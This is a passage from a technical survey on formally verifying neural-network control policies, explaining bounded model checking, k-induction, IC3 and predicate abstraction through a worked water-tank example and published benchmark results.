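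Checking a single decision of a ReLU network is already NP-hard, and a search over k decisions includes that problem. NP-hardness does not imply that SAT solving must take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, does require exponential time, but two papers refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) call slightly subexponential in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The refutation is asymptotic, not a measured speed-up of the solvers that model checkers use. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even an improved version of one of the algorithms would overtake the best existing ones only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

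Despite these limits, BMC was an advance for hardware, especially for finding faults. Biere and colleagues took a circuit that shares a resource among 15 users and removed some of its timing assumptions, so that a request could wait forever. Their SAT-based search found the fault in about a second, while the faster of two BDD-based programs took 1,429 seconds. They also checked a 16-bit multiplier, a kind of circuit that BDDs represent badly. The fastest SAT-based program checked all 16 output bits in about 18 minutes, while the better BDD-based program exceeded a gigabyte of memory on the ninth bit.

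According to the 2003 survey, BMC typically outperformed BDDs up to a depth of 60 to 80 steps. Solvers have improved greatly since then, but that range comes from circuits and is a poor guide to learned controllers, because a neural policy can add thousands of multiplications to the formula at every step.

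## k-induction: proving safety from short sequences of good states

Bounded model checking can show that a controller is safe for a fixed number of steps, but rarely for longer. k-induction adds a second query to the bounded search, and if neither query has a solution, the system is safe for runs of any length. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) set out the method for hardware circuits in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*. Like the bounded search, k-induction applies to learned controllers unchanged.

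### The base case and the inductive step

The algorithm works with a number k, usually starting at 1. The base case requires the first k states of every run to be good, where "good" only means "not bad". This is the bounded search at depth k − 1. The inductive step requires that no bad state ever follows k good states in a row, wherever the sequence begins. With T for the steps and B for the bad states, the solver looks for an exception:

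T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬B(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(sₖ₋₁) ∧ B(sₖ).

The formula I for the initial states does not appear, so s₀ can be any state, including one the system never reaches.

If neither query has a solution, no run reaches a bad state. Suppose some run did. By the base case, at least k good states would come before its first bad state. The last k of them, followed by the bad state, would solve the step formula, which has no solution.

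With k = 1, k-induction is ordinary induction, which tests whether the requirement itself is an inductive invariant. (Sheeran and colleagues count from zero, so their "depth 0" is k = 1 here.) A larger k lets the solver assume several good states in a row instead of one.

A solution to the base case is a real counterexample. A solution to the step is usually inconclusive because the sequence may start in an unreachable state, so the algorithm increases k and tries again. whiRL 2.0, a tool Amir and colleagues built for policies, alternates between the two queries until it finds a counterexample, proves the property, or runs out of time.

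### Why the tank needs k = 7

The tank starts at level 5, fills at levels 0 to 5, drains at levels 6 to 15, and must never be at level 9. The base case holds for every k, since the level only alternates between 5 and 6. The step is harder:

| k | Solution to the step formula | Copies of the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10, 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 11, 10, 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 4 |
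| 5 | 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 5 |
| 6 | 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9 | 6 |
| 7 | none | 7 |

At k = 7, the sequence would need a level that leads to 15. No level does, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the tank is safe.

The base case is still necessary. If the tank started at level 12, the inductive step would succeed at k = 7 anyway, because it doesn't depend on the starting level. Only the base case would find the run 12, 11, 10, 9.

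For a tank with levels 0 to N, the longest sequence of good levels before 9 runs from N down to 10, so the proof needs k = N − 8. A tank with levels up to 100 needs k = 92, although the network is the same and the water still only moves between 5 and 6. With no upper limit, no k is enough, because for any k there is a sequence that starts k levels above 9. *Bounded Model Checking and Induction* (de Moura, Rueß and Sorea, 2003) gives a simpler example, in which a number starts at 0 and grows by 2 at each step. The number never equals 3, but k-induction cannot prove this for any k, because the sequence …, −3, −1, 1, 3 can be extended backwards to include any number of good values before 3.

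The difficulty of a k-induction proof depends on how long the system can stay in good states before it enters a bad one, counting states that never occur in practice, rather than on the system's size in itself. Sheeran and colleagues proved a 1,000-bit counter correct with k = 3 in 44 seconds. The counter cycles through 2,000 states, so a bounded search would have to go almost 2,000 steps deep to visit them all.

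### Sequences that repeat a state

The method as described so far can fail for every k, even in a small finite system. In the tank with the sticking drain valve, draining leads to either x − 1 or x. The tank is still safe, but for any k the solver can now find the sequence 10, 10, …, 10, 9 as a counterexample to the induction step.

Sheeran and colleagues avoid this by adding the simple-path condition, which requires all the states in the sequence to be different:

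sᵢ ≠ sⱼ for all i < j.

With this condition the sticking tank needs k = 7, as before. The proof remains sound because, if a violation exists, a shortest run from an initial state to a bad one never visits the same state twice. The earlier argument applies to that run.

The condition makes k-induction complete for finite systems, meaning that if the system is safe, some k proves it. In a system with n states, a counterexample to the induction step at k = n would need n + 1 different states, so none can exist. This guarantee is mostly theoretical for a policy whose four inputs have ten values each, since n is then 10,000. It does not hold for infinite systems. In the tank without an upper limit, for example, the sequences that block the proof never repeat a state, so the condition does not exclude them. De Moura and colleagues recover completeness for some infinite systems by also forbidding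 sequences that contain two states equivalent for the purposes of the proof. In timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, such states form finitely many classes. A neural policy with real-valued inputs has no obvious grouping of this kind, since two neighbouring states can lead to different actions.

If every state has exactly one successor, the simple-path condition is unnecessary, because a system that returned to an earlier state would repeat the same loop of good states forever. The condition is therefore necessary because of the environment's open choices, not because of the network.

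Requiring all the states in a sequence to be distinct adds a constraint for each pair of states, that at least one state variable differs. A sequence of k good states contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for k = 20. Sheeran and colleagues considered this the limiting factor of their algorithm. Een and Sörensson later found a more efficient way to impose the condition and modified a solver to handle a series of related queries efficiently (*Temporal Induction by Incremental SAT Solving*, 2003).

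The full algorithm by Sheeran and colleagues also includes the completeness test from bounded model checking, and stops when no run from an initial state can continue without repeating a state. For the original tank, this test gives an answer well before k reaches 7. When runs can be extremely long without repeating a state, the inductive step is more likely to produce a proof.

### Two obstacles for learned controllers

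Training mostly shapes a network's decisions in the states seen during training, and its decisions elsewhere can be close to arbitrary. The inductive step also considers those other states, so the proof can fail for a policy that is safe in every real run because of what the policy would do in a state that never arises. This can happen even when the policy's decision there is sensible, as it is for the tank, where draining at level 10 blocks the proof.

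The other obstacle is the amount of computation. For the policy in the earlier example, which has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the step at k = 7 contains 7 × 128 = 896 ReLUs, and the base case contains another 768. Yang and colleagues unroll the network k + 1 times for the step, rather than k, because their requirements concern the policy's action.

A step query can also be harder than a bounded search of the same length. The bounded search starts from the initial states, which often determine whether many of the ReLUs are active. The step query can start from almost any state, so the solver has to consider both cases for more ReLUs.

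Sheeran and colleagues noticed that the failed attempts at smaller k took much longer than the final, successful one, so they let the user start at a higher k. This is safe because an induction step that succeeds for one k also succeeds for every larger k, and the base case covers all of the first k states. However, a counterexample may no longer be the shortest, and for a neural policy, starting too high adds unnecessary copies of the network.

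### Auxiliary invariants

The most general remedy is to tell the solver something about which states are reachable. An auxiliary invariant is a condition *Inv* that holds in every reachable state. Beyer, Dangl and Wendler (2015), in *Boosting k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants*, add it to the first state of the step:

*Inv*(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬B(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(sₖ₋₁) ∧ B(sₖ).

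Every sequence that starts outside *Inv* then drops out. For the tank:

| Auxiliary invariant | Longest run of good levels before 9 | k needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none, levels 0 to 15 | 15 to 10 | 7 |
| none, no upper limit | unlimited | no k works |
| x ≤ 12 | 12, 11, 10 | 4 |
| x ≤ 10 | 10 | 2 |
| x ≤ 6 | none | 1 |

All three invariants are easy to prove by ordinary induction, and they work equally well for the tank without an upper limit. The condition x ≤ 6 excludes level 9, so it proves safety by itself. The condition x ≤ 12 shows more typically how the technique helps. It permits the bad state, so it can't prove safety alone, but it reduces k from 7 to 4.

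Beyer and colleagues give a similar example from ordinary software. A variable s cycles through 1, 2, 3 and 4 while two counters increase alternately, and the counters must be equal whenever s returns to 1. No k proves this, because the step can start with s = −k and unequal counters, and the violation then appears only when s reaches 1. The program never produces a negative s, but the step doesn't rule one out. Adding s ≥ 1 makes k = 4 sufficient, and a stronger invariant that also relates the two counters reduces the required k to 2. Their tool runs an invariant generator alongside the k-induction. The generator starts with conditions that are easy to compute, such as ranges of values, and makes them more precise over time. Each new attempt at the step uses the best invariant so far.

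An auxiliary condition that seems plausible but hasn't been proved can lead to a false proof of safety. Beyer and colleagues describe an earlier method that assumed in the induction step, without proof, that some variables keep their starting values, and it "proved" an unsafe program safe. An engineer could make the same mistake by assuming that a robot's speed stays within the range observed during training. The safety proof would be invalid if the policy could leave that range.

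Failed attempts can suggest invariants. De Moura and colleagues compute the set of states from which the failing sequences start, assume these states are unreachable, and add that assumption to the requirement they are trying to prove. For the tank at k = 1, the failing sequence starts at 10, so the requirement becomes "neither 9 nor 10". The next failure starts at 11, and after six rounds the requirement excludes all levels from 9 to 15 and ordinary induction succeeds. At k = 3, two rounds are enough, excluding level 12 and then level 15. For the tank without an upper limit, excluding one level at a time never ends.

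This is harder with a large network, because the states that lead to a violation depend on the network's decisions. Describing them exactly may require a copy of the network inside the new requirement, which makes the next query even larger. IC3 also uses individual failures, but it tries to turn each one into a short condition that excludes many states at once. In whiRL 2.0's simpler approach, the user chooses which inputs or outputs to bound, and the tool repeatedly halves the range to find where a query changes from satisfiable to unsatisfiable.

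### Overlapping histories and retraining

Some policies allow an easier restriction. The internet controller Aurora receives three statistics for each of its ten most recent decisions, 30 numbers in total. At each step, three new numbers replace the oldest three and the other 27 shift along one place. If the solver could choose five consecutive inputs independently, it would have 150 free numbers. Amir and colleagues require the histories to overlap, which leaves 30 free numbers for the first input and three for each of the other four, or 42 in total. This excludes no real behaviour, because real histories always overlap this way. But the restriction doesn't ensure that the new statistics are realistic, so it complements an invariant rather than replacing it.

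The engineer can also change the controller. Suppose the tank's network were retrained to fill at level 10 and behave as before at every other level. An overfull tank would then end up alternating between 10 and 11 and never drain to 9, so k = 1 would be enough. The change would not affect normal operation, in which the tank never reaches level 10. But a tank that was somehow overfilled would stay overfull, so a controller that is easier to verify is not necessarily better.

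Engineers can reward behaviour that is both useful and easy to verify. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) found that their original spacecraft controller produced counterexamples in many regions at every k they tried. They then retrained a smaller network to steer the spacecraft more directly towards its target.

### Proving that something good keeps happening

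The same idea works for liveness. Let G(s) hold for the good states, which now means the states that the system should keep returning to. Amir and colleagues search for k consecutive states that are not good, again starting anywhere:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every sequence of k consecutive states contains a good one, so good states keep occurring forever. The query needs no separate base case because it already covers sequences that begin in an initial state. whiRL 2.0's reported liveness proofs for Aurora use this query, although Yang and colleagues later found that one of them used an incorrectly encoded property.

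For the tank, let level 5 be the only good state. The longest sequence that avoids it is 15, 14, …, 6, which has ten levels, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable at k = 11. With the auxiliary invariant "x is 5 or 6", k = 2 is enough. The proof also gives a time limit, which the liveness property does not require, so the method is stricter than necessary. In the tank without an upper limit, the water can start arbitrarily far above level 5, so no k works.

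The simple-path condition, which requires all states on a path to be different, is unsound for this query. For the tank whose valve can stick forever at level 6, the formula is satisfiable for every k, as it should be, because 6, 6, 6, … is a solution. With the simple-path condition, it would become unsatisfiable at k = 11 and appear to prove a false property. In a finite system this would happen for any liveness property, true or false, because a long enough path must repeat a state. Yang and colleagues include a condition against repeated states in their liveness scripts, so a proof from such a script needs a separate check for loops.

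A ranking function can prove liveness without limiting the time. It assigns each state a number that cannot decrease forever, and the solver checks that the number falls within k steps whenever the state is not good. For the tank, the distance |x − 5| works with k = 1, because the tank fills below level 5 and drains above it, so the distance shrinks by one each step. The check needs only one copy of the network, even when the tank has no upper limit. With real-valued states, the number must fall by at least some fixed amount each time, since otherwise it could keep shrinking without the system ever reaching the goal.

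A suitable function can be hard to find for a trained policy, which may move away from its goal before approaching it. Mandal and colleagues had this problem with the spacecraft's distance from its target. They instead proved the weaker condition that either the distance or the speed falls within k steps. This shows that the spacecraft eventually starts moving towards the target, but not that it arrives.

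## IC3: building an invariant one clause at a time

A good auxiliary invariant can make a k-induction proof much shorter, but the user or a separate tool has to find it. IC3 builds its own invariant from many small conditions, and each query in the basic algorithm covers at most one step of the system. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) presented it for hardware circuits. Bradley's program came third in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, narrowly behind two mature systems that each combined several techniques. *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability* (Een, Mishchenko and Brayton) then simplified the algorithm and gave it its second name, property directed reachability (PDR).

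### Frames

The original version of IC3 works on states made up of true/false variables, such as the bits of a number. A literal fixes the value of one variable. A cube combines several literals and describes the states in which all of them hold. The negation of a cube is a clause, which holds in every other state. If the tank's level is written in four bits, the cube "first bit 1 and second bit 0" contains levels 8 to 11, and the clause "first bit 0 or second bit 1" excludes exactly those levels.

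IC3 maintains a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, known as frames. F₀ describes the initial states. Each later frame consists of the requirement P (the state is not bad) and a set of clauses. Fᵢ admits every state that the system can reach within i steps, and usually many others as well. The following facts hold throughout:

- F₀ = I;
- Fᵢ ⟹ Fᵢ₊₁ (each frame admits at least the states of the one before);
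- Fᵢ ⟹ P (no frame admits a bad state);
- Fᵢ ∧ T ⟹ Fᵢ₊₁′ (a step from a state in Fᵢ always ends in Fᵢ₊₁).

If two neighbouring frames Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁ are equal, the last fact becomes Fᵢ ∧ T ⟹ Fᵢ′. Fᵢ is then an inductive invariant that contains the initial states and excludes the bad ones, so the system is safe.

### Working back from a bad state

In outline, the algorithm starts with k = 1 and does the following:

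1. Ask the solver for a state in Fₖ from which one step leads to a bad state. If there is none, go to step 4.
2. Otherwise, try to exclude this state, s, from Fₖ. If no state in the previous frame leads to s, add a clause that excludes s and as many similar states as possible, and return to step 1.
3. If some state t in the previous frame does lead to s, first exclude t from that frame in the same way, then try s again. If the search arrives at an initial state, stop. The chain of states from there to the bad state is a counterexample.
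4. Add a new frame, and copy each clause forward into the next frame if it still holds there. If two neighbouring frames now have the same clauses, stop, because the system is safe. Otherwise, add 1 to k and return to step 1.

Een and colleagues call a state, or a group of states, paired with the frame that has to exclude it a "proof obligation". Their program keeps a queue of these obligations and handles those with the earliest frame first.

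To find out whether it can exclude s from Fᵢ, the algorithm asks the solver for a solution to

Fᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬s ∧ T ∧ s′.

If no such step exists, and s contains no initial state, then ¬s is inductive relative to Fᵢ₋₁. The term ¬s in the query rules out steps that start inside s, which is sound because a run must enter s from outside before it can move within it. This term makes it easier to exclude large groups of states, but the measured benefit is modest. Een and colleagues solved 723 competition problems with it and 704 without it.

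The faulty tank fills from level 5 to level 9. IC3 can find this counterexample by working backwards from 9 through levels 8, 7 and 6 to the starting level. Once there are enough frames for a chain of this length, it finds the links in separate queries, each containing one copy of the network, whereas the bounded search needed a single formula containing four copies.

### The tank in four bits

For the safe tank, the starting level 5 is 0101 in binary and the bad level 9 is 1001. Two preliminary queries confirm that level 5 is not bad and cannot lead to a bad level in one step. F₁ then starts as "x is not 9". The solver looks for a state in F₁ that leads to 9 and returns x = 10, or 1010.

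The initial state, level 5, leads only to level 6, so F₁ can exclude level 10. If the clause excluded only level 10, the solver would then return the higher levels one by one. IC3 therefore generalises the clause by dropping one literal at a time from 1010, the cube for level 10, and checking whether the larger group of levels is still safe to exclude. Relative to F₀, the group must contain neither 5 nor 6.

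| Bits kept | Levels in the group | Contains 5 or 6? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1010 | 10 | no |
| 101– | 10 and 11 | no |
| 10–– | 8 to 11 | no |
| 1––– | 8 to 15 | no |
| –––– | 0 to 15 | yes |

The last attempt fails, so the algorithm puts the first bit back and adds the clause "the first bit is 0", which means x is below 8. No state left in F₁ leads to level 9. The clause also carries over to F₂, because levels 0 to 7 lead only to levels 1 to 6. The two frames are now equal, and "x is below 8" is the invariant.

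This run takes nine queries, each with at most one copy of the network. By comparison, k-induction needed k = 7 and a final step query with seven copies. In the version by Een and colleagues, the search starts from the bad state itself. Dropping bits in the same order turns 1001 into the same clause.

The order in which the algorithm tries to drop bits matters here. If it tries the first bit before the others, it gets the group "second bit 0", which contains levels 0 to 3 and 8 to 11. It can also exclude this group from F₁, since 5 and 6 both have a 1 in that position. However, level 12 drains to 11, so the clause does not carry over to F₂ and the algorithm needs at least one more round. On real circuits, the evidence about ordering is mixed. Bradley got poor results from an arbitrary fixed order, while Een and colleagues saw no difference when they reversed Bradley's preferred order or used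 a fixed one.

The tank's limit of 8 is also convenient because it is a power of two. Other limits on a single quantity are not much harder to express, since "x is at most c" never needs more clauses than x has bits. If the tank had levels up to 127, k-induction would need k = 119, while the condition "x is below 8" would take four clauses, one for each of the four higher bits. IC3 might find a different and longer proof first.

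### The cost of generalising

Generalisation determines how well IC3 works and takes most of its running time. Bradley tried a faster variant that put less effort into finding strong clauses, and it proved 28 fewer competition problems safe and found three fewer counterexamples. On a handful of problems, Een and colleagues found that their own program spent about 80% of its time excluding states, mostly on dropping literals.

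A complete search for the shortest clause would take too long, because a shorter clause can work even when a longer one fails. For example, suppose the algorithm tests the tank's groups against F₁ = "x is not 9" instead of F₀. The groups 1010, 101– and 10–– all fail, because level 11 or 12 leads into them from outside. The group 1––– succeeds, because it contains both levels. To limit the search, Bradley's program stops after three failed attempts and keeps the clause it has.

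Een and colleagues also shorten the cubes before generalisation starts. They set one bit of the predecessor to "unknown" and simulate a step of the circuit. If the unknown value does not affect whether the step reaches its target, they drop the bit without calling the solver. Their program solved 38 of 274 hard industrial problems with this method and 11 without it.

Researchers are still working on better ways to choose clauses. *A-IC3* (2026) uses machine learning to adapt generalisation for hardware. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to write the clauses, and *CIll* (2026) uses one to propose invariants from failed induction queries. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, as long as a solver checks it before the algorithm relies on it.

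Bradley proved that IC3 always terminates with the right answer on finite systems. But the worst-case bound is very large, because the number of frames can be as large as the number of states.

### From bits to numbers

The original algorithm can handle a policy in a bit-vector encoding. For models with unbounded numbers, an SMT solver answers the queries, and most of the algorithm stays the same. Cimatti and Griggio point out in *Software Model Checking via IC3* that finding predecessors is the exception. The solver might return a single point, and the algorithm could then exclude points forever, as in the tank without an upper limit.

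The program could instead compute a formula for all predecessors at once, but this often takes a lot of computation. Cimatti and Griggio compromised for linear arithmetic over the rationals. Their program splits the predecessor formula into cases, each a list of linear constraints, and uses the first one it finds. That case usually covers many states, and its boundaries can be slanted, as in x + y ≥ 12. Termination is no longer certain, because the general problem is undecidable.

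On 98 C programs, this version solved 46, while a tool based on predicate abstraction solved 66. Cimatti and Griggio raised their total to 74 by handling each program location separately and taking some clauses from the solver's proofs. Handling locations separately should help little with a learned controller, because a closed loop repeats one large step.

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2013), in *IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction*, avoid the predecessor problem by combining IC3 with predicate abstraction, which groups states by the conditions (predicates) they satisfy. IC3 then treats each predicate as if it were a bit. Let x ~ u mean that x and u satisfy the same predicates. To test a clause c against a frame F, the algorithm looks for a solution to

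F(x) ∧ c(x) ∧ x ~ u ∧ T(u, u′) ∧ u′ ~ x′ ∧ ¬c(x′).

The real step goes from u to u′, and the clause applies to states that look the same as u and u′. The formula still contains only one copy of T, and the algorithm doesn't have to work out in advance which groups can follow which.

For the tank, the first predicates are x = 5, from the initial condition, and x = 9, from the requirement. They don't distinguish between the other levels, so there seems to be a path from 5 to some other level and then to 9. The algorithm checks this path with a two-step bounded search and finds that no real run follows it. It then extracts a new predicate from the solver's proof, for example x ≤ 6, which separates level 6, which the tank reaches, from level 10, which leads to 9. No step leads from x ≤ 6 to a level above 6, so the proof is complete, and it also works without an upper limit. Clauses learned before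 a new predicate is added remain valid.

Cimatti and colleagues solved problems with up to 800 predicates, while methods that compute the grouped transitions explicitly tend to fail beyond a few dozen. On integer models in Lustre, a language for reactive systems such as embedded controllers, their program solved 933 problems, compared with 859 for a k-induction tool that generates auxiliary invariants in parallel. nuXmv includes this version of IC3.

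### Why a neural network may defeat IC3

Each IC3 query needs only one copy of the network, which seems a large advantage for a big policy but may not be enough, for several reasons. These reasons are based on how the algorithm works, not on measurements.

IC3 makes many queries, which is a problem if each one is slow. Bradley lists 28 competition problems that at most two rival programs also solved, and IC3 used between 4,428 and 753,335 queries on each. Bradley's program could answer several thousand queries a second because each one was trivial. A query that contains a trained network is unlikely to be trivial, because its starting states come from a whole frame, which may be broad enough to leave most ReLUs undetermined. If each query took one second, the shortest of those runs would last about 74 minutes and the longest almost nine days.

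The shape of the clauses may also be an obstacle. Een and colleagues note that their algorithm can learn clauses only over state variables, so a clause cannot refer to a weighted sum or to the output of a hidden neuron. The boundary between a neuron's active and inactive regions is usually slanted, because it depends on several inputs. A clause that only compares individual variables with constants excludes a box, and it may take many boxes to fill the space beyond a slanted boundary.

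Suppose a system has four quantities, each from 0 to 9, and the invariant must be exactly "their sum is at most 17". Take two different states whose quantities add up to 18. Any box that contains both also contains the state formed by taking the smaller value of each quantity. Its sum is below 18, so a clause that excluded the box would exclude a permitted state. Each of the 670 states with a sum of exactly 18 therefore needs its own clause. With 100 values per quantity and a limit of 197, the number of clauses rises to 666,700. Clauses over individual bits do no better, by a similar argument. For two quantities from 0 to 9 and a limit of 9, nine clauses are enough, so the problem comes mainly from the number of dimensions.

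However, a proof does not have to follow such a boundary exactly. Any inductive invariant that contains the reachable states and excludes the bad ones is enough, and a policy that stays far from bad states may have a simple one. But unreachable states can complicate the proof, as they do in k-induction. If the unreachable states that lead to violations are scattered, IC3 may need many separate clauses to exclude them.

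The numeric versions can express a slanted boundary with a single constraint, but ReLU networks are still difficult for them. A ReLU network computes a different linear function for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Cimatti and Griggio's method takes one alternative of the predecessor formula at a time, which for a network means the states that share one pattern. If thousands of patterns lead to the same bad state, the method may have to exclude thousands of predecessors, unless generalisation covers many at once. With implicit predicate abstraction, each query has one copy of the network, but checking an apparent counterexample of k steps requires k copies.

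The simulation method of Een and colleagues may also be much less useful for fully connected networks. In many circuits, an unknown bit affects only a few others, but in these networks it enters every sum in the first layer and can spread to all the outputs. The simulation would therefore rarely show that the bit is irrelevant.

Any of these obstacles could contribute to IC3's failure to finish on encoded policies in head-to-head tests, but it is unclear from the arguments alone which matters most. One way to find out would be to replace IC3's general solver with one designed for neural networks, but no published work appears to have done this for a learned policy. The method of Zhou and Tripakis comes close, but it checks a user-supplied invariant instead of building one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also combines induction over the control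 loop with a network verifier, without IC3's clause-by-clause search.

Such a combination would need a network verifier that answers quickly, explains why a query is unsatisfiable, and reuses work between queries. IC3 uses these explanations to drop literals with little computation, and it adds and removes clauses thousands of times in a run. A verifier that starts afresh on each query would lose both advantages.

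### Neural networks as invariants

A neural network can also serve as the proof rather than the system being checked. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) trained small networks as ranking functions, which prove liveness, for 194 hardware verification tasks. A follow-up, *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, extends the idea to safety. Its network assigns a number to each state, and the states at or below a threshold form the candidate invariant. A solver checks every possible step, and any step that breaks the conditions becomes new training data. Within a five-hour limit per task, the method proved 190 of 206 pure safety properties, while the established model checkers nuXmv and ABC each proved all 206. On properties that combine safety and liveness, it completed 172 of 209 tasks, against 154 for nuXmv and 96 for ABC. All of these tasks concern circuits,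 not learned controllers. To check a policy this way, the solver would have to reason about the policy and the invariant's network in the same query.

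## Abstraction refinement and its adaptation to policies

Abstraction refinement checks a smaller system in place of the original. The smaller system must allow everything the original can do, so if it can't reach a bad state, the original can't either. It usually allows extra behaviour too, and a violation that depends on this behaviour is a false alarm. After a false alarm, the model checker adds detail to the smaller system and tries again.

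### Grouping states by predicates

Predicate abstraction, which Graf and Saïdi introduced in 1997, groups states by the predicates they satisfy. With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ groups, and often far fewer, because some combinations are impossible (for example, a level cannot equal both 9 and 10). The abstraction has a transition from one group to another if the original system can step from some state in the first to some state in the second.

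Every real run passes through a sequence of groups, so if no path through the groups leads to a bad state, the original system is safe. A safe system can still have a path through the groups to a bad state, because a path may enter a group at one state and leave it from another even when the system cannot move between the two. A path to a bad state that matches no real run is called a spurious counterexample.

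Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues turned these false alarms into a way of finding better predicates. They published the method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), in 2000 and a longer account in 2003. It is a loop:

1. Work out the groups for the current predicates and the steps between them.
2. Search for a path from a group with an initial state to a group with a bad state. If there is none, stop, because the system is safe.
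3. Check whether a real run follows this path. If one does, stop and report it as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, add predicates that help to rule out the path, and return to step 1.

Suppose the only predicate for the tank is x = 9. It splits the levels into two groups, level 9 and all the others. The starting level, 5, is in the same group as level 10, which drains to 9, so the abstraction contains a path from the start to the bad state. The path is spurious because the real tank goes from 5 to 6.

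A common way to choose the next predicate is to calculate a weakest precondition, the condition that must hold now for a given condition to hold after the step. Draining replaces x with x − 1, so "x = 9 after draining" becomes x − 1 = 9 before it, or x = 10. The loop then continues as follows:

| Round | Predicates so far | Spurious path | New predicate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x = 9 | other levels, 9 | x = 10 |
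| 2 | x = 9, x = 10 | other levels, 10, 9 | x = 11 |
| 3 | x = 9 to x = 11 | other levels, 11, 10, 9 | x = 12 |
| 4 | x = 9 to x = 12 | other levels, 12, …, 9 | x = 13 |
| 5 | x = 9 to x = 13 | other levels, 13, …, 9 | x = 14 |
| 6 | x = 9 to x = 14 | other levels, 14, …, 9 | x = 15 |

After six rounds, the "other levels" are 0 to 8, and no step leads out of that group, so the tank is safe. Without an upper limit, the loop would never end, just as k-induction never finishes when it excludes one level at a time.

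If the first round had instead added x ≤ 6, the predicate from the IC3 example, one round would have been enough, whatever the upper limit, because no step leads out of levels 0 to 6. This predicate describes the levels the water can reach. The weakest preconditions describe a chain of levels that the tank never visits, the same chain that forces k-induction up to k = 7. Both sets of predicates lead to a correct proof, so the choice affects only the number of rounds, but the difference can be between one round and an endless loop.

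### Implicit predicate abstraction

Computing all the steps between groups can take a long time, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of predicates. Tonetta (2009) proposed skipping this calculation and leaving the groups implicit in the solver's formula. nuXmv uses the same idea in its IC3 for infinite systems, and also offers Tonetta's method, which combines the idea with k-induction. Vinzent and colleagues describe Tonetta's method as bounded model checking with k-induction inside a CEGAR loop.

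The solver looks for a sequence of real steps, but between two steps the state may jump to any other state in the same group. With ~ for "satisfies the same predicates", as in IC3, a path of k steps to a bad state is a solution to

I(u₀) ∧ T(u₀, v₁) ∧ v₁ ~ u₁ ∧ T(u₁, v₂) ∧ … ∧ vₖ₋₁ ~ uₖ₋₁ ∧ T(uₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ B(vₖ).

With the single predicate x = 9, the tank can go from 5 to 6, jump to 10, and drain to 9. The inductive step of k-induction allows the same jumps, and the simple-path condition now requires all the groups in the sequence to be different. Because there are finitely many groups, k-induction with a large enough k always determines whether the current abstraction is safe, even if the original system is infinite.

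For the tank with the predicates x = 9 and x ≤ 6, k-induction succeeds with k = 2, because the only good group that leads to level 9 contains levels 7, 8 and 10 upwards, and no other good group leads into that group. The original tank needed k = 7, and the tank without an upper limit had no proof by k-induction alone.

However, a query of k steps still contains k copies of the policy. The jumps can also make these copies harder to reason about, because each one may start from any state in a group instead of the state that the previous step produced. Good predicates can keep k small, but finding them requires solving the earlier rounds with worse predicates.

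### One decision per query

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2022), took the opposite route. They work out the steps between groups explicitly, one at a time, so that each query involves a single decision. Their method, policy predicate abstraction (PPA), keeps only the steps that the policy would take. A step from group A to group A′ by action a exists if some state s meets all of these conditions:

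- s belongs to A;
- a is possible in s, and one of its outcomes belongs to A′;
- the network chooses a in s.

The first two conditions alone give ordinary predicate abstraction. The third adds one copy of the network to the formula. PPA never needs more than one copy, however long the path through the groups is, but it has to run many more queries.

Vinzent and colleagues illustrate the test with two variables, x and y, each between 0 and 5, and the predicate x ≥ y. An action is possible when x ≥ y, and it lowers x by 1. To find out whether this action can lead from the group x ≥ y to the group x < y, the solver looks for a solution to

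x ≥ y ∧ x′ = x − 1 ∧ x′ < y

within the bounds. It finds x = y = 1, so ordinary predicate abstraction includes the step. Suppose the network has three outputs and n₂ belongs to this action. PPA adds the network's arithmetic together with n₂ > n₁ and n₂ > n₃. Only five states satisfy the first formula, those with x = y from 1 to 5. If the network prefers another action in all five, the step is absent from the policy's abstraction.

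Because the network makes this test slow, the program runs faster ones first. One leaves out the network, and another includes it but lets the inputs take any real value instead of only whole numbers. This second test can use Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. If either test has no solution, the full test has none. If Marabou's solution consists of whole numbers, the step exists. Otherwise the program picks an input with a fractional value and splits the query in two. Suppose the network takes an action only when an input x is between 5.2 and 5.8. Marabou might return x = 5.5, and the program would then try x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 6. Neither has a solution, so the network never takes this action when x is a whole number.

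These refinements were necessary in the 2022 experiments because the basic version, which passed every full test to the general-purpose solver Z3, rarely finished. The change that helped most was replacing Z3 with Marabou, using the splitting just described, for queries that contain a network.

PPA searches forwards from the groups that contain initial states and never examines groups that the policy can't reach. This is an advantage over k-induction, where any unreachable state may block the proof. In PPA, an unreachable state matters only if it shares a group with states that seem reachable.

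### When the network chooses another action

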